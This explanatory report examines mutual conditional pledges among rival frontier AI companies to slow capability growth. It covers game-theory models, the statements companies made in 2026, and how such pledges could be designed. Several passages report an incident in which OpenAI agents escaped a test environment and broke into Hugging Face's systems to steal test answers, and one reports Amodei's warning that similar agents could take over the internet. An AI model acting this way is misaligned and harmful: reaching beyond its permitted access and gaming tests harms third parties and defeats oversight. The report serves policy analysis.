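# Mutual conditional pledges among rival AI companies

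## Why rival AI companies would tie their promises together

A mutual conditional pledge is a promise of restraint that binds an AI company only if it also binds specified rivals. For example, a company might promise to delay its next large training run by three months, but only if its two closest competitors sign the same promise. Such pledges are one proposed way to achieve pacing, which means slowing but not stopping the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work keeps up.

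The rival companies are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the most capable level in the world. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) as the four biggest. Leaders of all four endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September 2026, beginning with Anthropic's chief executive in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Chinese developers, many of whose models anyone can download, are closing the gap, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

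Rival AI companies are competing for overlapping prizes. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, mentions talent, the best models, the top test scores, artificial general intelligence and recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. They are also competing for money. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the papers Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, reports that the company took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing power. A company with commitments that large cannot easily afford to sell the second-best model. Mowshowitz also finds a claim in the filing that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve recursive self-improvement.

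*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) explains why coming first could matter so much. The first company can patent its methods or keep them secret, win customers who then find it hard to switch, and take scarce hardware, data and researchers before anyone else does. If one company cuts its safety work to move faster, its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's gets worse, so the others have a reason to cut too. If all of them cut, each ends up in about the position it would have held had all been careful, but with riskier systems. This is a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each expects to gain by not cooperating. Askell and colleagues concede that the argument needs a real first-mover advantage, and that in many markets the late entrant does better by learning from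 the leader's research. They also argue that drug companies race without ruining one another's safety standards because regulation, liability and customers make a drug company bear the consequences of its own failures more than AI companies yet do.

Huamani and Chan (2026) note in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that a leading AI company could, in theory, slow down at any time. But slowing down alone may achieve little. Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, argues that a company with a lead can use it for safety work, but gains only as much time as the lead gives it, which may be very little in a close race. A company without a lead falls behind, and those still racing go on creating the danger it slowed down to avoid. The newsletter Memorandum reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped an earlier promise to pause on its own because, as its chief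 science officer, Jared Kaplan, argued, a lone pause would change who led the race without making the world safer. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement of July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies described the same pressure against slowing unilaterally.

Companies sometimes restrain themselves on their own. OpenAI paused parts of its model development after its agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which good practices spread because job candidates and customers reward them, and reports that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead. Amodei has an interest in this account, but the mechanism is plausible for practices that help a company hire. It is less plausible for a long delay in training, because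 the company would be giving up its lead.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Two games from game theory recur in this debate. In the prisoner's dilemma, the police hold two suspects in separate rooms, and each can keep silent or inform on the other. Each gets a shorter sentence by informing, whatever the other does, so both inform, and both serve longer than if they had kept silent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Albert Tucker came up with the story to explain to psychologists a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had tried out on colleagues in 1950.

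In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag if both stay at their posts, and either can catch a hare alone. Each hunter does best to stay if they expect the other to stay, but to go after a hare if they expect the other to leave, since waiting alone brings nothing. Hunting the stag together and hunting hares separately are both stable outcomes, because neither hunter gains by switching alone.

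One inequality from Askell and colleagues covers both games. Let *a* be what a company gets if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it alone defects, and *d* if both defect. Let *p* be its estimate of the chance that the rival cooperates. Then it should cooperate when

*p·a* + (1 − *p*)·*b* > *p·c* + (1 − *p*)·*d*.

In a prisoner's dilemma, *c* is larger than *a* and *d* is larger than *b*, so no value of *p* makes cooperation the better choice. Even a company certain that its rival will cooperate gains by cheating. In a stag hunt, *a* is larger than *c*, so cooperation is the better choice when *p* is high enough. Companies therefore mostly need reassurance about one another if the AI race is a stag hunt, but something has to change the payoffs if it is a prisoner's dilemma.

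Most commentary assumes the harder game, a prisoner's dilemma. Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks the companies themselves see it that way, with valuations above a trillion dollars discouraging any slowdown. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this picture, arguing that racing raises the risks, brings smaller benefits than its supporters expect and makes opponents more likely to race.

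Carlsmith puts numbers on the dispute for two countries building superintelligent AI. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50% if you build it first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if neither of you rushes. If your rival rushes, you should too, because that lowers the risk and you would prefer to win. If your rival holds back, rushing raises the risk by 40 percentage points, and it is easy to believe that no victory is worth that. Nothing outside the game enforces this restraint. Carlsmith also warns that in a stag hunt, a player who announces that the others will surely defect helps to bring that about.

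The percentages are invented, of course, and a company may not weigh extinction as a country would. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask what happens between two firms that care only about profit. Each firm chooses its speed of development at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (full speed). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, somewhere in between. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms run the risk of a disaster that ends the profits of both. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, β the rate at which the rival's progress lowers it, and λ the danger of an all-out race, expressed as a constant rate of disaster. For two firms that start level with safety knowledge, three ranges follow:

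- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), both firms earn more from a race than from pacing, and lasting joint pacing is not stable.
- If λ lies between that value and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both stable.
- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is stable and an unconditional race is not, since even a firm whose rival never slows gains from slowing briefly.

The middle range resembles a stag hunt, because both firms would prefer to pace together but a firm that slows alone does worse than if it had raced. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations, α is 2, β is 1, *g* is one half, the firms discount future profit at a rate of 3, and λ is 0.9, between the limits of 0.5 and 1. By their formulas, joint pacing from a tie is worth 0.400 to each firm per unit of its current profit, and a race is worth 0.345. If a firm with a small lead slows until a rival that keeps racing catches up, and then races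 again, it gets 0.340, slightly less than the 0.345 it would have got by racing from the start.

The prisoner's dilemma returns once firms can hide their work. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between when a firm builds a model and when its rival sees it. If the danger is moderate and the delay is long enough, joint pacing stops being stable even when both firms still prefer it to a race, because a firm can build up a lead before the other responds. Whether AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma therefore depends partly on how much they can see of one another's work.

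Whether rival companies would tie their promises together also depends on how dangerous they think the technology is. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two reckless players earn 2 each per round and two careful players earn only 1 each. With those payoffs alone, nobody would want a pledge. But reckless players also build up a risk of losing everything. Over the whole game, two careful players can expect 59 each, while two reckless ones can expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster, so two careful players do better once the risk passes about 13%. A company that puts the risk at 2% would therefore prefer that both sides be reckless, while a more worried competitor with the same products in the same market could prefer that both be careful. Carlsmith similarly argues that players who do not believe in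 the danger at all will rush whatever others do, and would refuse a general slowdown even if someone offered it.

Which game the companies face also depends on what they are restraining. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of scenarios for testing AI models, classifies capability races as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, which seems a sensible first guess. Anyone designing a pledge to slow development has good reason to plan for the prisoner's dilemma because, as Askell and colleagues note, every adjustment that solves it would also solve a stag hunt, but not vice versa.

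### A three-company example

In this example, three companies, A, B and C, each either hold back or race. The payoffs below are in arbitrary units and combine everything a company cares about, including profit and its own exposure to a disaster.

| What the companies do | Payoff to each that holds back | Payoff to each that races |
|---|---|---|
| All three hold back | 6 | – |
| Two hold back, one races | 2 | 9 |
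| One holds back, two race | 0 | 5 |
| All three race | – | 3 |

If B and C both hold back, A gets 6 by holding back and 9 by racing. If one of them races, A gets 2 by holding back and 5 by racing. If both race, A gets 0 by holding back and 3 by racing. A always gets 3 more by racing, so A races, and B and C do the same for the same reason. Each ends up with 3, though all of them prefer the 6 they would get by all holding back. Racing harms the other companies more than it helps the racer, so the combined payoff falls from 18 when all hold back to 13 when one races, 10 when two do, and 9 when all three do.

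The ranking of 6 above 3 is an assumption about real companies, and the evidence for it is mostly what their staff have said. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Staff can easily say such things without their company slowing down. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, suspected a bid for regulation that would favour the big companies, and he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government.

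An ordinary promise does not get the three companies out of the trap. If A promises to hold back whatever happens, A gets 0 when the others race. If B and C have made such a promise, A can collect 9 by staying out of it. Suppose instead that the three draft a pledge to hold back that takes effect only if all of them sign. Without all three signatures it binds no one, and everybody races as before. A now chooses between signing and refusing:

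| | B and C both sign | At least one of them refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A signs | 6 | 3 |
| A refuses | 3 | 3 |

Company A never does worse by signing than by refusing, and it does better if B and C also sign. The condition rules out the payoff of 0, because A never holds back alone. It also rules out the payoff of 9, because B and C are released from their pledges if A refuses. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic set a similar condition in June 2026, supporting a pause only if several well-resourced developers in several countries agreed to stop on the same terms.

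In the right-hand column, where B refuses, A gets 3 whether or not it signs. A then has no positive reason to sign, so nobody signing is also a stable outcome. If signing also has a minor drawback, such as lawyers' fees or an awkward conversation with investors, the decision becomes a stag hunt, in which each company wants to sign only if it expects the other to. This is still better than the original game, in which A would not hold back even if it were sure the others would.

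All of this assumes that signers comply. The condition addresses the fear of moving first, but it doesn't reduce the temptation to cheat once the pledge is in force. The payoffs are still those in the first table. If A breaks the promise while B and C keep it, A's payoff rises from 6 to 9 and theirs fall from 6 to 2. That is less than the 3 they would each have had with no pledge, so signing is safe only for a company whose fellow signers keep their word.

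The drafters of a real pledge have to decide what each company owes the others, which rivals must sign before anyone is bound, and what to do about a capable developer that stays outside. They also have to choose what event or measurement starts the restraint and what ends it. Signers need a way to check on one another without revealing their secrets, and someone they trust to hold the signatures and rule on breaches. They also need to know whether a rival has signed sincerely or has picked a condition it expects never to be met. The drafters must settle what a company forfeits if it cheats, what the others may do if one leaves, and whether the prospect of dealing with the same rivals again is enough to keep companies honest or the pledge needs government backing. Competitors who agree to produce less, or to produce it later, may also be breaking competition law.

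## What AI companies have offered one another so far

AI companies were promising to slow down or stand aside well before 2026. In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI planned to work out the details case by case, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

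This promise depends on a rival's success rather than its restraint. The rival owes nothing in return and does not have to agree to it. OpenAI would judge whether the other project was careful enough and close enough to success, and a company that is behind can usually find some fault with the leader. The clause also does not require anything of OpenAI while OpenAI is ahead.

In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk, who launched xAI the same year, but no lab paused.

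Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, attributes this to mistrust: no lab could be confident that the others would follow. Amodei's explanation is that nobody knew what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Both explanations could be true. If mistrust was the obstacle, a promise to pause if rivals did might have worked in 2023, but leading companies that saw no use for a pause would have turned down that promise too.

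At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish thresholds at which the risk from a model would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risk it could not keep below them.

In the Seoul commitments, rival companies agreed to the same text on the same occasion, but each company's duties are the same whether or not the others keep theirs. Each company also sets its own thresholds and judges its own models. If its safeguards satisfy those thresholds, it can train new models as fast as it likes.

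In the summer of 2026, two of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while trying to steal the answers to a test. The episode illustrates the difficulty of letting a company judge whether its own pledge applies. Hugging Face contained the break-in days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that several outside experts thought the episode might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety policy, at which OpenAI has pledged to pause development until it has better controls. By late July OpenAI had shut off the unreleased model involved but had not confirmed whether the episode met the threshold, and because OpenAI made the pledge on its own, Anthropic and Google have no right to an answer.

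### Anthropic's conditional offer of June 2026

*When AI builds itself* (June 2026), an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describes AI's growing part in building AI. They wrote it for the Anthropic Institute, a research group inside Anthropic. Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter, on average, as they had between 2021 and 2025. Anthropic also picked 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone down a wrong path, and asked various Claude models what they would have done next. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared the answers. The best model of April 2026 beat the researcher 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of the previous November. When the researcher's choice had been good, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

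If this trend continued, AI systems might eventually design their own successors, and people might lose control of them. Favaro and Clark therefore wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development. They imagined systems that would let developers verify that others around the world had slowed or stopped. If such systems existed, they wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too.

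Of all the statements discussed here, this one comes closest to a mutual conditional pledge. It is still some way from being one:

- **"We expect that we would"** is a forecast. If Anthropic decided not to slow down after all, it would have predicted its own behaviour wrongly, but it would not have broken a promise.
- **"Slow down or temporarily pause"** covers everything from a delay of a few weeks to a complete stop. Anthropic could choose whichever it liked.
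- **"Other developers at or near the frontier"** has no names or numbers attached. OpenAI and Google might be enough, or Anthropic might also wait for several Chinese companies. Elsewhere in the essay, a meaningful pause requires several well-resourced labs in more than one country.
- **The systems for verification** did not exist in June 2026, so no rival could have met the condition by slowing down the next day.

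Felstead reads the sentence as a market leader saying it is prepared to halt its most lucrative work if its competitors verifiably do the same. This treats an expectation as a commitment, though it is a natural reading. Scientific American stayed closer to the text, reporting Anthropic's view that companies at the frontier should be ready to slow down.

Favaro and Clark acknowledged that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but they did not propose answers. They thought verification would be harder than in nuclear arms control, because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and whoever carried on secretly could take the lead. Treaties such as the one on intermediate-range nuclear missiles had needed decades to build the necessary infrastructure and trust. Anthropic promised to research the problem and to hold discussions with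 policymakers, researchers and other AI companies over the following months. Because the terms of a pause are still unsettled, the offer is closer to an invitation to negotiate than to a contract that a rival could sign.

The essay also fits a change in Anthropic's position. Only four months earlier, the company had dropped its promise to pause alone, and its new statement depends on what its rivals do. The new position is easier to defend as strategy but much less likely to require anything of Anthropic.

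### The employees' statement of July 2026

In July, staff at several rival companies issued a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. Its only request is that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI research.

The signatories were employees, and they did not commit their employers to anything or ask any company to slow down at that point. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that many of the signers he had talked to did not want a pause. He said they were worried about how the technology was advancing and wanted to be able to slow down later with support from a third party.

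Even so, some of the signatories had a good deal of influence over their companies. Amodei and Kaplan signed from Anthropic, and Pachocki and the chief research officer, Mark Chen, signed from OpenAI. Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, and Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed too. Anthropic could now identify two senior people at OpenAI who might take a proposal for joint restraint seriously.

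John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote in a personal comment that he signed *Pacing the Frontier* partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". A worry is common knowledge when everyone has it, knows that the others have it, and knows that the others know this too. That could be enough to start joint restraint in a stag hunt, but not in a prisoner's dilemma. Schulman also wanted the labs to start designing these mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

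### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September 2026 Amodei went further and called for companies to slow how fast they improve their models. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own next generation. His second was that the Hugging Face incident had convinced him that a group of agents with similar faults and greater abilities could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months, perhaps by taking over the entire internet. He thought every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it.

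Under Amodei's proposal, companies would take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well. His plan has three steps that different parties would have to take, though not strictly in order.

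**Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company would give a team of outside reviewers, from an organisation such as the AI testing group METR, ongoing access close to that of an employee. They would check whether the company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, and would report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately and unilaterally, and called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. Its commitment is unconditional, so it holds even if no rival follows. Anthropic could keep it in full without slowing its training, though the evaluators could confirm a slowdown if one happened.

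Amodei proposed that frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Such an agreement could include a mutual pledge on pace, but he did not write that Anthropic would accept a given limit if OpenAI and Google accepted it too. He added that some of the most useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support.

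The June essay required developers in several countries to take part, but under the September plan companies in democracies could take this second step without China. In a passage that Berkowitz quotes, however, Amodei warned that Chinese projects would pull ahead if these companies slowed by more than the lead American companies have over Chinese ones. How much restraint he would accept therefore depends partly on companies that would not take part, and on a lead that is hard to measure.

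**Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Huamani and Chan describe the levels of agreement Amodei had in mind. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as producing biological weapons. In a harder one, governments would agree to test models before release, possibly through a global standards body. A still harder one would set a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. Amodei argued that a country would lose little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", much as Cold War treaties capped missile numbers but left each side its deterrent. These agreements would be between governments, so this step includes no offer that one company could accept from another.

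### What the rivals agreed to

The other three companies' leaders replied the same day, and Berkowitz quotes them. Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, shared the essay an hour after it appeared and wrote, "Dario is right." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote at 12:30 p.m., "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, wrote of the essay, "The details need working through, but the direction is correct."

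Of these leaders, only Altman clearly took up the first step. According to Huamani and Chan, he called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would follow suit. Two frontier developers promised the same thing within days of each other, but neither promise depends on the other. If OpenAI never admitted an evaluator, Anthropic's promise would still stand. The posts that Berkowitz quotes from Musk and Hassabis do not mention evaluators, and Musk's three words could refer to the whole plan or just the general warning.

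All three replies express agreement about pace, but none contains a commitment. Altman's "we" might mean OpenAI, the industry or the whole country, and he gave no rate, date or condition. Hassabis endorsed a direction but left open the details that would determine what a company has to do. OpenAI could have trained its next model at full speed the following week without clearly violating anything Altman had said.

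Altman welcomed a federal framework of safety standards, but said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing AI safety. This makes it harder for OpenAI to blame the law if it fails to act on its own safety work. It does not settle whether OpenAI could lawfully agree with Anthropic on how fast to develop models.

There is also some reason to discount the replies. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety ahead of growth may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Congressional elections were 51 days away, and members of Congress were pressing to act on AI. A company under that pressure can benefit from endorsing restraint in general, whatever it intends to do. Altman did also announce that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. That decision may have hurt OpenAI,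 but it did not limit what the company could train.

### No signed pledge by December

No two frontier developers appear to have signed a mutual conditional pledge on pace by early December 2026. Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei said the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had advocated similar steps across the industry. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had also delayed training. But in his November essay, Amodei called the company's measures "voluntary and unilateral" and looked to legislation to pace the industry. He also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement in June that it would expect to join a temporary pause.

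The table sorts the main statements by what each depends on. The last group contains appeals, proposals and expressions of agreement that bind no company.

| Type | Statement | Who would do what | Condition | Response from rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | Amodei's first step, September 2026 | Anthropic admits embedded evaluators | None | OpenAI said it would follow suit |
| Unconditional | Altman on evaluators, September 2026 | OpenAI admits embedded evaluators | None stated | Anthropic had already committed |
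| Conditional on risk | Seoul commitments, 2024 | Each company refrains from developing or deploying a model | It cannot keep the risk below its own threshold | 16 companies signed, each bound separately |
| Conditional on risk | OpenAI's "critical" threshold | OpenAI pauses development until it has better controls | The risk reaches the threshold | None needed |
| Conditional on rivals | OpenAI Charter, 2018 | OpenAI stops competing and helps the other project | A safety-minded rival is close to success | None needed |
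| Conditional on rivals | Anthropic's June essay, 2026 | Anthropic "expects" to slow down or pause | Others verifiably do the same, using systems that did not yet exist | No public acceptance known |
| Binds no company | Open letter, 2023 | All labs pause for six months | None | No lab paused |
| Binds no company | *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | The US government supports work on tools for pacing | None | Staff of several rival companies signed |
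| Binds no company | Amodei's second step, September 2026 | Companies in democracies agree on limits to pace | Government support for some forms of coordination | General agreement from Altman, Musk and Hassabis, with no limit named |
| Binds no company | Amodei's third step, September 2026 | Governments negotiate limits with one another | Authoritarian governments take part | Addressed to governments |

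## What makes a pledge mutual and conditional

To turn any of these statements into a mutual conditional pledge, a company would have to put three things in writing: a restraint, such as a three-month delay to a training run; a condition specifying which rivals, or how many, must also be bound by their own pledges; and a commitment to hold back as soon as that condition is met, without a further decision by its board. The pledge is mutual if the company also counts toward its rivals' conditions.

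Several other kinds of statement look much like this one. The sample sentences below are invented, and all of them concern the same delay.

| Kind of statement | Sample sentence |
|---|---|
| Mutual conditional pledge | "We will delay our next large training run by three months if pledges to do the same bind Company B and Company C." |
| Unilateral promise | "We will delay our next large training run by three months." |
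| If-then commitment | "We will delay our next large training run by three months if our current model can help a novice make a biological weapon." |
| Joint contract | "Companies A, B and C will each delay their next large training run by three months." |
| Statement of willingness | "We would be open to delaying our next large training run if our competitors did the same." |

A company that unilaterally promises a delay is bound by it even if its rivals train at full speed. Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises about embedded evaluators are also unilateral. AI Lab Watch, a website that scores AI companies and lists their commitments, recommends conditional pledges for steps that burden a company heavily and achieve little unless its rivals take them too. It also recommends that the company explain how it could be assured that they will.

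An if-then commitment depends on a danger appearing rather than on rivals signing. Companies can combine the two conditions, so that a pledge takes effect once rivals sign and the restraint starts after a bad test result. The distinction is less clear in one version of *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal by Alaga and Schuett, in which a single auditor tests several developers' models and all of the developers must pause certain work if any model fails. Company B's test could therefore stop Company A's research, but the trigger is still a failed test rather than B's decision to sign. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes each developer as making its own agreement with the auditor, so unless A adds a condition about B, A must pause over its own failures even if B never signs.

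A joint contract is closest in effect to a set of mutual conditional pledges. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues point out in *A commitment folk theorem* (2010) that an ordinary contract is already conditional, since each party's commitment to honour it depends on the other's. In their example, a buyer and a seller are in an estate agent's office full of contracts, and the sale goes through only if both sign the same one. Companies can instead write pledges separately, months apart and with different conditions, which helps if they find it hard to negotiate. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) notes that a set of one-sided conditional commitments can be equivalent to an unconditional joint one. Its example is an American plan for electing the president by popular vote, in which each participating state commits its electoral votes to the winner of the national vote, on condition that enough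 other states do the same.

A company that only says it is willing to coordinate gives its rivals nothing to rely on. In September 2026, Altman told Fortune that the industry needed to put egos and competition aside, and suggested that a coordinated plan might be coming soon (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). Those remarks would not have obliged OpenAI to sign a pledge to delay if Anthropic had signed one.

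### Pledges that wait for each other

Suppose company A's pledge is binding if company B's is, and B's is binding if A's is. This wording is consistent with both pledges being binding, since each then meets the other's condition. It is equally consistent with neither being binding, since then neither condition is met and neither company has broken a promise. The two companies could therefore sign in good faith and later disagree about whether they had promised anything.

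Kalai and colleagues find the same ambiguity in the prisoner's dilemma. If two players each commit to matching the other's move, they can keep their commitments by either both cooperating or both defecting. If one commits to matching and the other to doing the opposite, no pair of moves satisfies both commitments. Similarly, two competing shops can't both keep a promise to charge $50 less than any competitor.

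Pledges that depend on a rival's behaviour also have a timing problem. If A will slow down only once B has, and B only once A has, each can wait indefinitely. Anthropic's June offer depended on other developers verifiably slowing down, so it might have had this problem if a rival had copied it word for word. Kalai and colleagues avoid the problem by making each player's commitment depend on the other player's chosen commitment rather than on the resulting move.

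The companies still need a rule, accepted in advance, for choosing between "everyone" and "no one":

1. Put every signatory on a list.
2. Strike out any company whose condition fails, counting only the companies still on the list.
3. Repeat until no more conditions fail. The pledges of the companies left on the list then take effect.

In the two-company case, both companies start on the list, both conditions hold, and both pledges take effect. For a longer example, suppose A requires at least one other company, B requires at least two others, and C requires A.

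| Who signs | What happens | Whose pledges take effect |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | Every condition holds straight away | A, B and C |
| A and B | B has only one partner and drops out, which leaves A with none | Nobody |
| A and C | Both conditions hold straight away | A and C |
| B and C | B has only one partner and C lacks A, so both drop out | Nobody |

C's refusal ends the whole arrangement, even though A's pledge didn't require C in particular. A's condition counts companies whose pledges are in force, not just companies that have signed. If it counted signatures, B's signature would satisfy it even after B had dropped out, and A would hold back alone. With the payoffs from the earlier three-company example, A would then get 0 instead of the 3 it could have had in an all-out race.

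If only A and C sign, the same payoffs give them 2 each and B 9, so A and C would have done better with no pledge at all. The rule worked properly, but A and C had required too few signatories. Choosing the activation quorum, the number or set of signatories needed before a pledge binds anyone, is a separate decision.

The rule also needs conditions that never become harder to meet as more companies join, such as "at least one other company pledges". With a condition like "exactly one other company pledges", the result can depend on whether the custodian, the third party that holds the pledges, removes companies together or one at a time. Suppose A, B and C would each pledge alongside exactly one rival, perhaps because they fear that a pledge by the whole industry would look like a cartel. With all three on the list, every condition fails. If the custodian removes all three together, nobody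 is left, although any two could have pledged together. If the custodian removes A first, B and C stay.

With conditions of the "at least" kind, the order in which companies are removed from the list makes no difference. If a group's conditions would all hold with only that group's pledges in force, extra companies cannot make those conditions fail. The whole group is on the list at the start, so none of its members can be the first to drop out. The final list therefore contains every such group and is itself the largest one.

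*Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues, 2023) uses a more general version of the rule that also sets how much each party must do. In its example, country A offers to cut 1 gigatonne of carbon for every 2 gigatonnes cut worldwide, up to 10 a year. Countries B, C and D each offer to cut 8 if the world total reaches 30. The offers add up to 34, so all four take effect. Without D, the total would be 26, so B and C would drop out and A would owe nothing. AI companies could do the same with months of delay. If each of three companies offered to match the shorter of the other two companies' delays, up to limits of six, four and three months, all three would owe three months.

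Heitzig and colleagues mention that countries that already act unconditionally have less left to offer. Anthropic put itself in that position with its promise on evaluators, because it could no longer have withheld the promise if OpenAI had refused to follow.

### What the theorems prove

*Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces the idea of conditional promises in game theory to Thomas Schelling's 1956 work on bargaining and to a 1971 book by Nigel Howard, in which only one player at a time could make a move depend on the other's.

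In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) lets both players make conditional commitments at once. Each player in a prisoner's dilemma submits a computer program that chooses their move and can read the other player's program. Both submit the same short program, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. The texts match, so both cooperate. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most the payoff for mutual defection, which is lower than the payoff for mutual cooperation. Neither player can therefore gain by switching, even though they play only once.

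Tennenholtz then extends the result to any game with a finite number of players and moves. Let *v*ᵢ be the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold player *i* if they all act against that player:

*v*ᵢ = min over the others' strategies of (max over *i*'s strategies of *i*'s payoff).

Any set of strategies that gives every player at least *v*ᵢ is the outcome of some program equilibrium. The program contains the agreed moves and a punishment for any player whose program differs. In the three-company example, *v*ᵢ is 3, because a company that races gets at least 3 whatever the others do. Joint restraint gives each company 6, so it qualifies. If A races while B and C hold back, B and C get only 2 each, which is below the minimum.

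The proof assumes that the players share a programming language, that the programs can read one another in full, and that the players carry out the moves the programs choose. It also relies on identical wording, so even a moved comma could turn cooperation into defection. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) calls these equilibria "very brittle". It studies programs that run the other players' programs to see what they would do, and so treat differently worded programs alike if they act alike. This approach also gives a general theorem if the programs share a source of random numbers, but without that source it cannot reach all of Tennenholtz's outcomes. Companies that write their own pledges face a similar problem, since someone has to decide whether two differently worded pledges to delay amount to the same restraint.

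Kalai and colleagues replace the programs with any device that sets a player's move based on which device the other player chooses. In their example of a divorce, each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. If one spouse hires a flexible lawyer, the other can do no better than to hire one too. Kalai and colleagues prove that for any two-player game with finitely many moves, some set of devices can support every achievable pair of average payoffs that gives each player at least *v*ᵢ. Players can always choose to play the original game without a device. The result also holds for more than two players if those who punish a deviation can coordinate.

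This covers outcomes that Tennenholtz's theorem doesn't, because the players can randomise together. Suppose two players can each fight or yield. If both fight, they get 2 each, and if both yield, they get nothing. If only one yields, that player gets nothing and the other gets 10. Players who randomise separately can get at most 3⅛ each on average, but if they toss a coin to decide who yields, they average 5 each. They can do this without an outsider if each submits a sealed 1 or 2, and one player yields if the numbers match and the other if they differ. Neither can rig the odds, provided the other picks at random. Two AI companies could use the same method to decide which of them releases a finished model first.

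Both theorems show that conditional commitments can support restraint, but not that companies will choose it. It is also an equilibrium for both sides to choose tough lawyers. Kalai and colleagues accept that so many equilibria make coordination difficult, but they expect that parties who can talk beforehand, even without binding themselves, will usually sign the same contract. They also leave open whether their devices would be natural in real life.

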